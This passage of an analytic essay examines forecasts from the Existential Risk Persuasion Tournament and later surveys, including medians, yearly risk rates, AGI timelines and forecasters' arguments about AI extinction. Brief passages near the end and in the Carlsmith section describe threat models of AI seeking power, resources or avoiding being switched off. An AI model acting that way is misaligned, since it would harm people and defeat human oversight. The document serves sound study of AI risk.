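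The median forecaster for 2050 may also not be the median forecaster for 2100. Suppose Ana gives 9% by 2050 and 9% by 2100, because she thinks the danger will be over by mid-century. Ben gives 1% and 30%, and Carla gives 3% and 4%. The median is 3% for 2050 and 9% for 2100, so two thirds of the risk appears to come after 2050. But two of the three forecasters, Ana and Carla, put all or most of the risk before 2050. If enough of the tournament's participants disagreed about timing in this way, the rates in the first table could reflect a view that few of them held.

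Medians for separate causes also don't add up to the median for all causes. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2050 from AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes add up to 0.04%, while their median for extinction from any cause is 0.3%, about seven times as much. The main tournament did not ask about extinction from disease, because some funders worried that the discussion could spread dangerous information, but disease seems too small a risk to explain the difference. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from natural and engineered pathogens added up to only about 0.012%.

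A more likely explanation is that different superforecasters worried about different things. If one fears AI, another fears pathogens and a third fears something nobody has thought of, all three give a high total, but the median for each cause stays low because most of the group is unworried about it. The yearly rates for AI extinction come from these medians, so they describe the middle forecaster's view of AI and probably understate how much AI contributed to the group's overall worry. The any-cause extinction rate is also flat after 2030, which is hard to reconcile with an AI rate that rises almost fivefold after 2050, unless the superforecasters expected some other danger to recede.

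### How fragile the later rates are

People tend to give round numbers, and the yearly rates are sensitive to rounding. The AI experts' median for catastrophe by 2050 was 5%. If it had been 4%, a small difference for the median of 30 people, their rate would have been 0.19% a year for 2031–2050 and 0.17% a year after 2050. Most of the apparent fall in the rate after 2050 would have disappeared.

The fall in the yearly catastrophe rate after 2050 also disappears among the participants who best predicted other forecasters' answers. Among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people), the rate rises slightly, from 0.023% to 0.028% a year. Among the top fifth of AI experts (five people), it roughly doubles, from 0.024% to 0.051%. These subgroups are small, but together with the natural-disaster check and the effect of rounding, their results make it unwise to treat the fall as a finding about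 what forecasters believed.

The late timing of the superforecasters' extinction risk is better supported. The top 16 place about 98% of the risk of AI extinction by 2100 after 2050, compared with 92% for the group as a whole.

Rounding affects the rates for the years before 2030 differently. A superforecaster who writes "one in a million" probably hasn't weighed it against one in 300,000. Since *F*₁ is zero at the start, the yearly rate is proportional to the forecast for 2030. If the median should have been three times higher, so should the rate. The rates for 2031–2050 barely depend on the superforecasters' answers for 2030, because they are so small compared with those for 2050.

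A catastrophe is also harder to assign to a period, because the deaths can be spread over five years. If AI caused a famine that began in 2028 and reached the threshold in 2032, the famine would count towards the forecast for 2050 but not the one for 2030.

The uncertainty about dates matters most for the period up to 2030, because the five-year window is more than half of those 8.17 years. In the most extreme case, if every catastrophe took the full five years, only one that began in the first 3.17 years could be complete by the end of 2030. Dividing by 3.17 instead of 8.17 raises the early rates to 0.11% a year for the experts and 0.0032% for the superforecasters. Both are still far below the rates for 2031–2050, so the uncertainty about dates cannot account for all of the rise. The extinction question avoids this problem because it has no five-year window.

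### Working out a curve for each forecaster

The institute has published the participants' individual answers, which would allow a better analysis. An analyst could match each person's forecasts for the three dates, exclude anyone who gave a lower number for a later date, and apply the formula to everyone else. The results would show how many forecasters expected the yearly risk to peak before 2050, how many expected it to keep rising, and whether the experts and superforecasters differed on this. Answers of exactly zero would cause less trouble than they do for some kinds of average, because a person who gives zero for 2030 and 1% for 2050 has a yearly risk of zero in the first period.

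One way to get a single curve for a group is to average the members' cumulative forecasts for each date and convert the averages into rates. Unlike medians, averages of consistent forecasts always remain consistent from one date to the next, and averages for separate causes can be added when the causes don't overlap. But a few very high answers can dominate the average.

The closest published analysis, *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo 2024), uses a simpler method that gives each person a constant yearly rate based only on their forecast for 2100. Among the nonzero forecasts of AI extinction, the highest rate is 3.19% a year, which means about a 92% chance of extinction by 2100. The lowest is about one in eight trillion a year. A reader, Michael Dickens, found yearly rates harder to think about than totals, and Grilo later added the totals to the accompanying spreadsheet.

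A constant rate is good enough for Grilo's purpose of measuring how much the forecasters disagreed, but it would misrepresent when they expected the danger. At the constant rate that matches the superforecasters' median for 2100, the risk of AI extinction by the end of 2030 would be about 0.04%. Their actual median for 2030 was 400 times lower.

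## Forecasts of when advanced AI arrives, set against the forecasts of risk

Two people who agree about how dangerous advanced AI is can still give very different chances of an AI disaster by 2050 if one expects advanced AI to arrive decades later than the other does. A fixed delay can't explain all of the difference between the superforecasters and the AI experts, but timing could explain part of it. The tournament also asked when advanced AI would arrive, and those forecasts can be used to estimate how much.

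### Two definitions of arrival

One question asked how likely it was that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Bostrom is the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made worries about advanced AI widely known, and AGI is, roughly, AI able to do what humans can. People disagree about the exact definition, so the question relied on one well-informed person's judgement. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives these medians:

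| Group | Number answering | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Experts in all fields | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

Only five AI experts answered, compared with 29 or 30 for the questions about risk.

Forecasters had to guess what Bostrom would count as AGI, and one clue is an earlier definition of his. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, he and Vincent Müller asked AI experts in 2012 and 2013 when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a demanding standard, since many professions involve physical work. In September 2025, Al-Sibai quoted Bostrom in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* as saying that the world was "on the track towards" AGI, which suggests that Bostrom thought it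 had not arrived. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would turn 127 in 2100, so the high forecasts for that year make sense only if participants were thinking about AGI and ignoring his lifespan.

The other question asked when developers would train, test and make public a single AI system that could do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it as a machine
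- answer questions well across many fields of expertise
- solve programming problems of the kind that employers set in job interviews, taken from a benchmark called APPS
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

The superforecasters' median date for this "advanced AI" was 2060, and the median of nine AI experts was 2046. Both groups gave wide 90% ranges, 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters and 2029 to 2100 for the experts, and each group's median fell inside the other's range.

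Both groups apparently thought Bostrom would be harder to satisfy than the four tests. If the probability of AGI rises in a straight line between the dates in the table, it reaches 50% in about 2077 for the superforecasters, 17 years after their date for advanced AI, and in about 2055 for the AI experts, nine years after theirs.

Both groups also expected slower progress than some other forecasters did. When the tournament closed, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 on a set of tests easier than the tournament's, and by 2040 on a harder set.

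### Risk divided by the chance of AGI

The risk-to-AGI ratio used here is a group's forecast of AI risk divided by its probability of AGI by the same date. It is a rough guide to how dangerous the group thought AGI would be. The superforecasters gave a 0.03% probability of extinction from AI by 2050 and a 20.5% probability of AGI by then, so their ratio is about 0.15%. The table uses the Bostrom question for AGI and the risk medians that Hadshar reports.

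| Outcome | Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| | AI experts | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 1% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| | AI experts | 3.9% | 10.9% | 13.8% |

Between 2030 and 2100, the ratio of the probability of extinction to the probability of AGI by the same date rises about 50-fold in the superforecasters' forecasts and about 16-fold in the experts'. If AGI had a 3% chance of killing everyone, and any extinction happened immediately, the ratio would be 3% for every date.

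A delay between AGI and the disaster would make the ratio rise. If AGI needs ten years to gain the means to kill everyone, an AGI built in 2045 adds to the probability of AGI by 2050 but not to the probability of extinction by then. The ratio would also rise if AGI stayed dangerous year after year, because a later date allows more years for something to go wrong. Or forecasters may have expected the AI systems of the 2080s to be more dangerous than those of the 2040s.

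The forecasts for 2050 and 2100 give some idea of which explanation fits. If all the danger came at the moment AGI arrived, the risk would grow between those dates by the same factor as the probability of AGI. If AGI instead posed the same danger each year it existed, the risk would grow in proportion to the expected number of years with AGI. A year in which AGI has a 20% chance of existing counts as 0.2 of a year. On the straight-line assumption, the superforecasters' medians imply 2.2 expected years with AGI by 2050 and 26 by 2100, and the experts' imply 5.9 and 39.

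| Forecast for 2100 divided by forecast for 2050 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if all the danger comes when AGI arrives | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Expected if the yearly danger stays constant after AGI | 12 | 6.7 |
| Actual, AI extinction | 13 | 2.7 |
| Actual, AI catastrophe | 2.9 | 2.4 |

A constant risk of about 1 in 7,000 in each year after AGI arrives would match the superforecasters' median extinction forecasts almost exactly, at 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. These forecasts can be explained without assuming that later systems are more dangerous. The experts' extinction forecasts of 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100 fit a danger that comes soon after AGI. A 3.8% chance that AGI kills everyone nine years after it arrives would give both figures.

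The groups may therefore have pictured the danger differently. The experts' forecasts fit the fear that people get one chance to make AGI safe, while the superforecasters' forecasts fit a lasting hazard, more like nuclear weapons. But this contrast and the late rise in the superforecasters' yearly risk both depend on their median for extinction by 2050 being fairly exact. If that median were 0.1% instead of 0.03%, their forecasts would fit a danger that comes all at once.

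The superforecasters' probability of catastrophe grows more slowly than their probability of AGI, which fits neither pattern. They may have expected some of the risk before 2050 to come from AI that falls short of AGI.

### How much of the gap comes from timelines

The AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2050 is 37 times the superforecasters'. The experts also gave AGI by 2050 a probability of 46%, which is 2.2 times the superforecasters' 20.5%. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its AGI forecast gives 2.4% for the experts and 0.15% for the superforecasters, a 16-fold difference. The 37-fold gap is therefore roughly the product of a factor of 2.2 from timelines and a remaining factor of 16.

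If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' probability of AGI and kept their own ratio of extinction risk to AGI probability, their forecast for extinction by 2050 would have risen from 0.03% to 0.07%. The experts' forecast was 1.1%.

To express the timeline factor as a share of the gap, one can compare logarithms. The natural logarithm of 2.24 is 0.81, and that of the full gap, 36.7, is 3.60. Timelines therefore explain 0.81 ÷ 3.60, or about 22%, of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The same calculation for every date gives:

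| | | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | Timeline factor | 9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| AI extinction | Full gap | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |
| | Remaining factor | 22 | 16 | 6.8 |
| | Share from timelines | 41% | 22% | 7% |
| AI catastrophe | Full gap | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| | Remaining factor | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| | Share from timelines | 62% | 42% | 9% |

After adjusting for the difference in AGI timelines, the experts' forecasts imply that AGI is three to five times as likely to cause a catastrophe as the superforecasters' forecasts imply, at all three dates. The difference in timelines is enough to explain why the unadjusted gap shrinks from a factor of 35 for 2030 to under six for 2100.

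Timelines explain only about 63% of the narrowing for extinction. The rest comes from a shrinking disagreement about how likely a catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone. The experts' implied probability of that is 5.7 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only 1.4 times for 2100. The 200-fold gap for 2030 is the product of three smaller disagreements. Compared with the superforecasters, the experts thought AGI by 2030 was nine times as likely, their ratio of catastrophe risk to AGI probability was 3.9 times as high, and they thought a catastrophe was 5.7 times as likely to cause extinction.

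Differences in AGI timelines hardly affect the forecasts of risk by 2100. Most participants in both groups expected AGI by then, and a superforecaster who raised its probability from 75% to 87% would raise a 0.38% forecast for extinction to only 0.44%. In January 2023, Samotsvety's members gave AGI by 2100 a probability of 81%, between the medians of the tournament's two groups, but they gave an AI takeover 25%, far above either group's forecast of catastrophe. A difference of six points in the probability of AGI could not produce a difference that large in the risk, although the comparison is loose because Samotsvety defined AGI by a difficult Turing test.

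### Disasters without AGI

Using the risk-to-AGI ratio means assuming that AGI has to exist before AI can kill on this scale. Some participants believed this. Hadshar quotes one team's summary: "a catastrophe at this magnitude would likely only occur if we have AGI". But other teams discussed AI-designed pathogens, which a small group might be able to make with help from a system well short of AGI.

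Let *A* be the probability of AGI by some date. A consistent forecaster's ratio is then

ratio = (risk if AGI arrives by then) + (risk if it does not) × (1 − *A*) / *A*

The last term can't be negative, so the ratio is an upper limit on the risk that the forecaster attaches to AGI. How much it overstates that risk depends on *A*. In the superforecasters' forecasts for 2030, *A* is 1%, so the formula multiplies the risk from weaker AI by 99. A 0.01% risk of catastrophe from weaker AI would be enough to produce their entire ratio of 1%, even if they thought AGI was harmless over that period. For 2100, the multiplier is only 0.34 for superforecasters and 0.15 for experts.

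The ratios for 2100 are therefore a much better guide to how dangerous each group thought AGI would be than the ratios for 2030, which are nearly useless for that purpose. The 41% and 62% shares for 2030 have the same problem, because if most of the risk before 2030 came from AI weaker than AGI, disagreement about when AGI would arrive could explain little of the gap.

The Bostrom question also understates the probability of AGI for forecasters who expect AGI to be quickly fatal. Bostrom could not affirm that AGI exists if it had killed everyone, so these forecasters should give the question a lower probability than AGI itself. The effect is small even for the experts, whose median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 is only 3%.

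### Five people and mismatched samples

The median of five answers is the third-highest answer. By the calculation used earlier for the 29 experts, the true median of the population these five came from lies between their lowest and highest answers about 94% of the time, so the margin of error is as wide as the full range of their answers. Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of the AI experts' answers to the Bostrom question roughly tripled over the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell by 42%. With so few experts, one of them changing their mind could have caused most of that increase.

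The timeline share for 2030 is especially sensitive to who answered. The median forecast for AGI by 2030 was 3% among experts from all fields and 9% among the five AI experts who volunteered an answer. Using 3% lowers the timeline factor from nine to three and the timeline share of the extinction gap from 41% to 21%. The larger group includes nuclear and biological specialists, so it isn't clearly a better match for the AI experts who forecast the risk. For 2050 and 2100, the two groups gave nearly the same answers.

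Only about 30 of the 88 superforecasters and five of the 29 or 30 AI experts whose forecasts produced the risk medians answered the Bostrom question. If the experts who chose to forecast AGI had shorter timelines than the other experts, the true timeline factor is smaller than the one in the table.

Dividing one median by another can also mislead when the same people answer both questions. Suppose Ana gives AGI a probability of 80% and disaster 8%, Ben gives 50% and 0.5%, and Carla gives 10% and 2%. Dividing each person's disaster forecast by their AGI forecast gives 10%, 1% and 20%, with a median of 10%. But the median disaster forecast is 2% and the median AGI forecast is 50%, which gives 4%. A distortion of this size could easily affect the tournament's ratios, but it would have to be much larger to erase a 16-fold difference. The institute later avoided this problem by asking participants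 directly how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070.

### Other ways of measuring the timeline factor

A better test is whether different measures of timelines give similar results, and one such measure is the date of advanced AI. If the probability rises in a straight line between the dates by which each group gave advanced AI a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of arriving, the superforecasters' forecasts imply a 32% chance by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100, and the AI experts' forecasts imply 53% and 95%.

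Another estimate comes from a model built by Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. The model estimates when AI will reach human-level performance on a "transformative task", using assumptions about spending and algorithmic progress. Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into the model. It gave transformative AI a 38% chance by 2050 and 66% by 2100 using the superforecasters' forecasts, and 49% and 74% using those of experts from all fields. Most of the model's assumptions are Epoch's, so these results are not the participants' own overall views, but they show how differently the two groups forecast spending and algorithmic progress.

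The ratio method may understate the effect of timelines. It counts the higher chance that AGI exists by a given date if it arrives earlier, but not the extra years in which it could do harm. If AGI is dangerous in every year that it exists, one can instead compare the two groups' expected years with AGI, which are 5.9 and 2.2 by 2050, and 39 and 26 by 2100.

| Measure | Factor, 2050 | Share of extinction gap, 2050 | Factor, 2100 | Share of extinction gap, 2100 |
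|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom question, AI experts | 2.2 | 22% | 1.16 | 7% |
| Bostrom question, experts in all fields | 2.2 | 22% | 1.14 | 6% |
| Date of advanced AI | 1.7 | 14% | 1.19 | 8% |
| Epoch's model | 1.3 | 7% | 1.12 | 6% |
| Expected years with AGI | 2.7 | 27% | 1.50 | 20% |

On all five measures, timelines explain about a quarter or less of the extinction gap for 2050 and a fifth or less for 2100. They may matter more for catastrophe, where the expected number of years with AGI accounts for about half of the gap for 2050.

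### AGI without an economic explosion

The forecasts are different for economic upheaval. The tournament asked how likely it was that, in some year before 2100, world GDP would exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. The world economy usually grows by about 3% a year, so this would be about five times the normal rate. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75%, and the median of five AI experts was 25%.

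The experts' probability of explosive growth is nine times the superforecasters', slightly more than the eightfold gap in their forecasts of extinction by 2100. Dividing each group's extinction risk by its probability of explosive growth gives 14% for superforecasters and 12% for experts. On this measure, the groups disagreed about whether AI would transform the world but differed little on how dangerous the transformation would be.

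This result is unreliable. The experts' figure again comes from five people, and in the survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts gave a median of only 5% for the same question, while the superforecasters gave 3%. With those figures, the disagreement about growth explains about a quarter of the extinction gap. Explosive growth is also a poor precondition for AI catastrophe. The superforecasters' median for catastrophe by 2100 is 77% of their median for explosive growth. If catastrophe required explosive growth, these medians would imply that about three in four cases of such growth lead to the death of a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters surely did not believe this, so they must have expected many of the catastrophes to happen without explosive growth.

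The superforecasters thought AGI by 2100 was about 75% likely and explosive growth less than 3% likely, so most of them must have imagined an AGI that Bostrom would recognise but that never caused explosive growth. Such an AGI sounds much less powerful than the one many AI experts worry about. Some of the remaining factor may therefore reflect a disagreement about what AGI would be able to do, which is easy to miss because both groups use the same word. The answers also depend on how a question defines AGI. The superforecasters later gave only 13% to AGI by 2070 when the definition required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or have a comparable effect.

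### Timelines in 2026

The institute has since surveyed a group of superforecasters who expect AGI at least as early as experts do. They belong to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey, run in April and May 2026, defined AGI as an affordable commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at most of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both see an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

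Together, those answers imply that the superforecasters saw about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, roughly twice the tournament's median for 2050. The panel's members and its definition of AGI differ from the tournament's, so this comparison only roughly measures how far opinion moved. But because the timeline factor is now close to one, longer timelines can no longer explain why superforecasters would forecast lower AI risk than experts do.

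## The survey after the tournament about risk if AGI arrives by 2070

The tournament did not ask forecasters how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived by a given date. The institute included several such questions in a survey of participants afterwards, which helps separate disagreement about danger from disagreement about timing. When both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was still six times the superforecasters'.

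The survey's answers deserve less trust than the tournament's. The institute ran the survey from November 2022 to February 2023. It offered no reward for accuracy, and participants answered without discussing the questions. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months, so some participants may have answered before its release and others after trying it. The questions about extinction combined small probabilities, distant dates and a hypothetical condition. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) lists all three among the things that made forecasting unusually hard in its own study of AI risk.

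### The questions and the answers

In the survey, AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world about as profoundly. "Transformative AI" meant the explosive growth described in the tournament's question, with world GDP more than 15% above its previous peak. The table gives the medians that Hadshar reports, and its last row shows the same people's answers from the tournament.

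| Question | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (23) | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% | 4 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |
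| AI extinction by 2100, with no condition (tournament) | 0.225% | 2% (21 people) | 9 |

The figures in the last row are lower than the medians for all participants (0.38% and 3%), so the people who skipped the survey tended to be more worried than those who answered it.

The gap between the groups narrows from a factor of nine to a factor of six when forecasters assume AGI by 2070. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what AGI would do, which agrees with the estimates from the tournament's timeline questions.

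The gap narrows further, to a factor of three, when the question assumes transformative AI instead of AGI, but only because the experts' answer drops from 6% to 3%. The superforecasters gave 1% in both cases. The experts' lower figure is odd, since an economy growing five times faster than usual seems like a sign of more powerful AI. Perhaps some experts reasoned that if people are still around to measure GDP, AI has probably stayed under control. The difference may also be due to chance, since only 23 people answered.

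The questions were also ambiguous about the cause of extinction. The institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and give "the probability of human extinction", without saying that AI had to be the cause. Their answers for 2100, 1% and 6%, equal the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause among superforecasters and experts in all fields, respectively. Taken literally, this would mean that AGI adds nothing to the risk of extinction, which few of the AI experts can have believed. Most participants probably answered about AI alone, but some may have included nuclear war or pandemics, which would make the survey figures too high as estimates of the risk from AI.

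### Whether the answers add up

A forecaster's answers about AGI and extinction have to fit together. Either AGI arrives by 2070 or it doesn't, so the overall risk is an average of the risks in those two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. This is the law of total probability:

*P*(extinction) = *P*(AGI) × *P*(extinction if AGI) + *P*(no AGI) × *P*(extinction if no AGI)

For the superforecasters, the first product is 13% × 1%, or 0.13%. Their overall forecast was 0.225%, so futures with AGI by 2070 supply about 58% of it. The other 0.095% must come from futures without AGI by 2070, which make up 87% of the total. Dividing 0.095% by 0.87 gives a risk of about 0.11% in those futures. The same steps for the experts give these results:

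| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk by 2100 from futures with AGI by 2070 | 0.13% | 1.2% |
| Overall AI extinction risk by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Share from futures with AGI by 2070 | 58% | 60% |
| Implied risk if AGI does not arrive by 2070 | 0.11% | 1.0% |

Nobody gave the figures in the last row, but they are plausible. Some of that risk would come from AGI that arrives between 2071 and 2100. If this AGI were as dangerous as AGI that arrives by 2070, it would have to arrive in about 11% of the futures without AGI by 2070 to account for all of the superforecasters' figure, and in about 17% to account for the experts'. These percentages would probably need to be higher, because AGI built in 2090, for example, would have only ten years to cause extinction before 2100. The rest of the risk could come from AI short of AGI, for example if it helped someone design a pathogen.

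Futures with transformative AI by 2070 account for much less of the risk, about 17% for superforecasters and 23% for experts. Both groups apparently thought AI could kill everyone without first causing an economic boom.

These shares are rough. A reader of Hadshar's post pointed out that an answer of "1%" could be rounded from something like 0.55%. If the superforecasters' 1% stands for a value between 0.5% and 1.5%, their share from AGI by 2070 could be from 29% to 87%.

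Medians also need not obey the law of total probability, even when every forecaster does, for the same reason that dividing one median by another can mislead. A large discrepancy of this kind appeared in a separate project by the forecasting company Good Judgment, which asked superforecasters about Carlsmith's argument that AI systems might seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument has six premises, all of which must be true for the catastrophe to happen. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith notes that the median probabilities for the premises multiply to about 0.2%, whereas the superforecasters' overall probability was 1%. An error that large could easily change the survey's 60% substantially, so the fact that both groups' answers nearly add up is only mild evidence that they were consistent.

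### Danger before and after 2100

Superforecasters put the risk of extinction, given AGI by 2070, at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so two thirds of the risk they forecast falls after 2100. Experts put it at 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, so only a seventh falls after 2100.

Turning these answers into yearly rates requires assuming a date for AGI. If it arrives in 2050, the superforecasters' answers imply a risk of about 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000, both before and after 2100. The experts' answers imply 0.12% a year up to 2100 and 0.011% a year afterwards, which is about half the superforecasters' rate. If the experts' yearly rate had stayed at 0.12%, their forecast for 2200 would have been 17% instead of 7%.

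The superforecasters seem to have thought that AGI could cause extinction in any year after it arrived. The experts seem to have thought that most of the danger would come within a few decades of AGI's arrival, and that anyone who survived them would be fairly safe. The tournament's forecasts for 2050 and 2100 fit this contrast. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics in a follow-up study were nearly as worried as their opponents about the next thousand years.

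The survey adds little support to this reading, though. The experts' risk after 2100 is the difference between two rounded medians, and if they had forecast 10% for 2200 instead of 7%, 40% of their risk would have fallen after 2100. Their forecasts conditional on transformative AI do put 40% of the risk after 2100, and they imply a yearly risk in that period almost identical to the superforecasters'. An expert who feared one decisive moment should have given a similar pattern with and without that condition.

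Dangers other than AI could also explain part of the superforecasters' rise from 1% to 3%. Their tournament medians for extinction from any cause imply a risk of about 0.014% a year after 2050, or 1.4 percentage points over a century. Their AI medians imply about half that rate, so other dangers could account for roughly a third of the increase if participants took the survey question literally.

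### Why the survey gave AGI only a 13% chance

The superforecasters' 13% for AGI by 2070 is hard to reconcile with their answers to the Bostrom question. For the superforecasters who answered both that question and the survey, linear interpolation between the median forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives 43% for 2070. The same method gives 62% for the five AI experts who answered both, while the 23 AI experts in the survey gave 20%.

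The difference in definitions is probably the main reason. Bostrom might call a system AGI long before AI can cheaply replace every plumber and nurse. The definition also made a large difference to the answers of Good Judgment's superforecasters, who gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 but an 80% chance of the advanced, planning AI systems in Carlsmith's argument by then. Carlsmith accepts that both estimates could be right because the thresholds differ, but leaves open whether that difference justifies such a large gap.

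The mix of respondents probably matters too, at least for the experts. Their median for explosive growth by 2100 fell sharply when 23 of them answered instead of five, while the superforecasters' median barely moved when their number rose from 34 to 78. So a change in respondents or incentives seems a less likely explanation for the superforecasters' low AGI figure. ChatGPT doesn't easily explain it either, because an impressive new AI system should have made AGI seem closer.

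Some participants contradicted themselves. The questions about transformative AI and explosive growth described the same event, so its probability by 2070 can't be higher than its probability by 2100. Yet the superforecasters' medians were 3.75% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, and the AI experts' were 15% and 5%. If everyone in a group had given the later date at least as high a probability as the earlier one, the group's median would have been at least as high for the later date too. Perhaps participants thought of new technology when asked about transformative AI and of economic history when asked about growth.

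The survey also asked participants whether they agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. About 38% of the superforecasters agreed or strongly agreed, but only about 26% had given AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%. Among experts from all fields, the figures were 61% and 36%. Hadshar concludes that the forecasters' views appear inconsistent. The two extra years can hardly explain such large differences, though some people may have had a looser idea of AGI in mind when they agreed.

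Forecasts of individual trends implied much higher probabilities than forecasters gave when asked directly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's model, using the superforecasters' forecasts of AI trends, produced a 53% probability of transformative AI by 2070, compared with the 3.75% the superforecasters gave in the survey. For experts from all fields, the figures were 65% and 16%. One possible reason for the gap is that AI could meet the model's definition of transformative without causing explosive growth. The superforecasters may also not have considered what their own forecasts of progress implied.

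These inconsistencies limit the use of the figures for risk given AGI. Multiplying the superforecasters' 1% by the 43% from the Bostrom question gives 0.43%, nearly twice their overall forecast for AI extinction by 2100. For the experts, 6% times 62% gives 3.7%, also nearly twice their overall forecast. The 1% and 6% make sense only for the survey's more demanding kind of AGI. For AGI that only has to meet Bostrom's standard, the overall forecasts imply a risk by 2100 of at most about 0.5% for superforecasters and 3.2% for experts.

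Combining the survey with newer timelines requires the same care. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' medians imply about a 60% chance of AGI by 2065, three times what the AI experts gave for 2070 after the tournament. Multiplying that 60% by the earlier AI experts' 6% would give a 3.6% risk of extinction by 2100 from futures with early AGI alone. But the 2026 definition of AGI covers only jobs that are mainly non-physical, so it describes a less capable AI than the one the 6% was for.

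## The arguments forecasters gave and why few changed their minds

Most participants expected AGI by 2100, so their disagreement about extinction was mainly over what AGI would do. Hadshar quotes nine teams' summaries of their discussions, which include each side's arguments.

These summaries show which arguments people made, but not how many people accepted each one or how much it changed their forecasts. Some forecasters may have chosen a number first and found reasons later. One participant, commenting on Hadshar's post, recalled with some doubt that about an eighth of the group had copied Carlsmith's chain of premises and filled in their own probabilities. The participant suspected that long chains push people towards answers near 5%, because people give each step a probability fairly close to 50%. For example, six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%.

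### Whether existing methods would lead to AGI

By 2022, developers had made AI systems much more capable by training larger models on more data with more computing power. Scaling laws describe how performance improves as these inputs grow. Forecasters disagreed about whether further scaling would be enough to reach AGI.

Sceptics thought AGI would need at least one scientific breakthrough, whose timing nobody can predict, and perhaps a much better understanding of the human mind. They pointed out that enthusiasts such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made bold predictions before. One team also expected criminals, protesters and hostile states to slow AI by corrupting its training data or sabotaging data centres.

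Forecasters who were more worried about AI pointed to how often it had beaten expectations. One listed four recent systems, including Google's language model PaLM, and thought most researchers ten years earlier would have considered any of their abilities very unlikely by 2022. Sceptics answered that skill in particular domains is not general intelligence.

This dispute is mostly about when AGI will arrive, and disagreement about timing explains only a small part of the gap in extinction forecasts for 2050 and 2100. But the dispute may also affect how large forecasters think the risk is, since someone who expects current methods to stall may picture a fairly weak AGI. In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023), Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, guesses that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century was about how powerful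 AI would become.

According to McCluskey, many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. They also remembered that the internet had done less for economic growth than its promoters predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress.

### Whether AI could kill nearly everyone

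One team thought the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps 10,000 belong to uncontacted tribes. An AI seeking resources or trying to avoid being switched off would gain little by hunting them down. One team compared these people to raccoons, which nobody expects an AGI to exterminate because they pose no threat to it. Others expected the world's armed forces to fight back while the AI was still gathering the means to attack.

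Some forecasters replied that an AGI could invent technologies nobody has thought of. Others suggested that extinction could be a side effect, since an AI that changed the atmosphere or the climate for its own purposes would kill people on remote islands without having to find them. This answers the point about remote tribes well, but it assumes an AI with power over the whole planet, which many sceptics doubted would exist this century.

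The argument about remote populations applies to extinction and hardly at all to catastrophe, since a catastrophe could kill 800 million people without reaching places like the Sahara. It could therefore mainly explain one part of the extinction gap, the groups' disagreement about how likely a catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone. On a logarithmic scale, that part is nearly half of the gap for 2050 but only about a sixth for 2100, so the difficulty of reaching everyone can't be the main reason the groups disagreed about the century as a whole.

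A few forecasters thought killing even a tenth of humanity would be too hard. Those who disagreed often imagined AI worsening an existing danger, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. One team noted that AI could also help defenders, for example by speeding up vaccine development, though producing enough vaccines would still take time. These points apply to both outcomes.

### Whether AI would have a reason to

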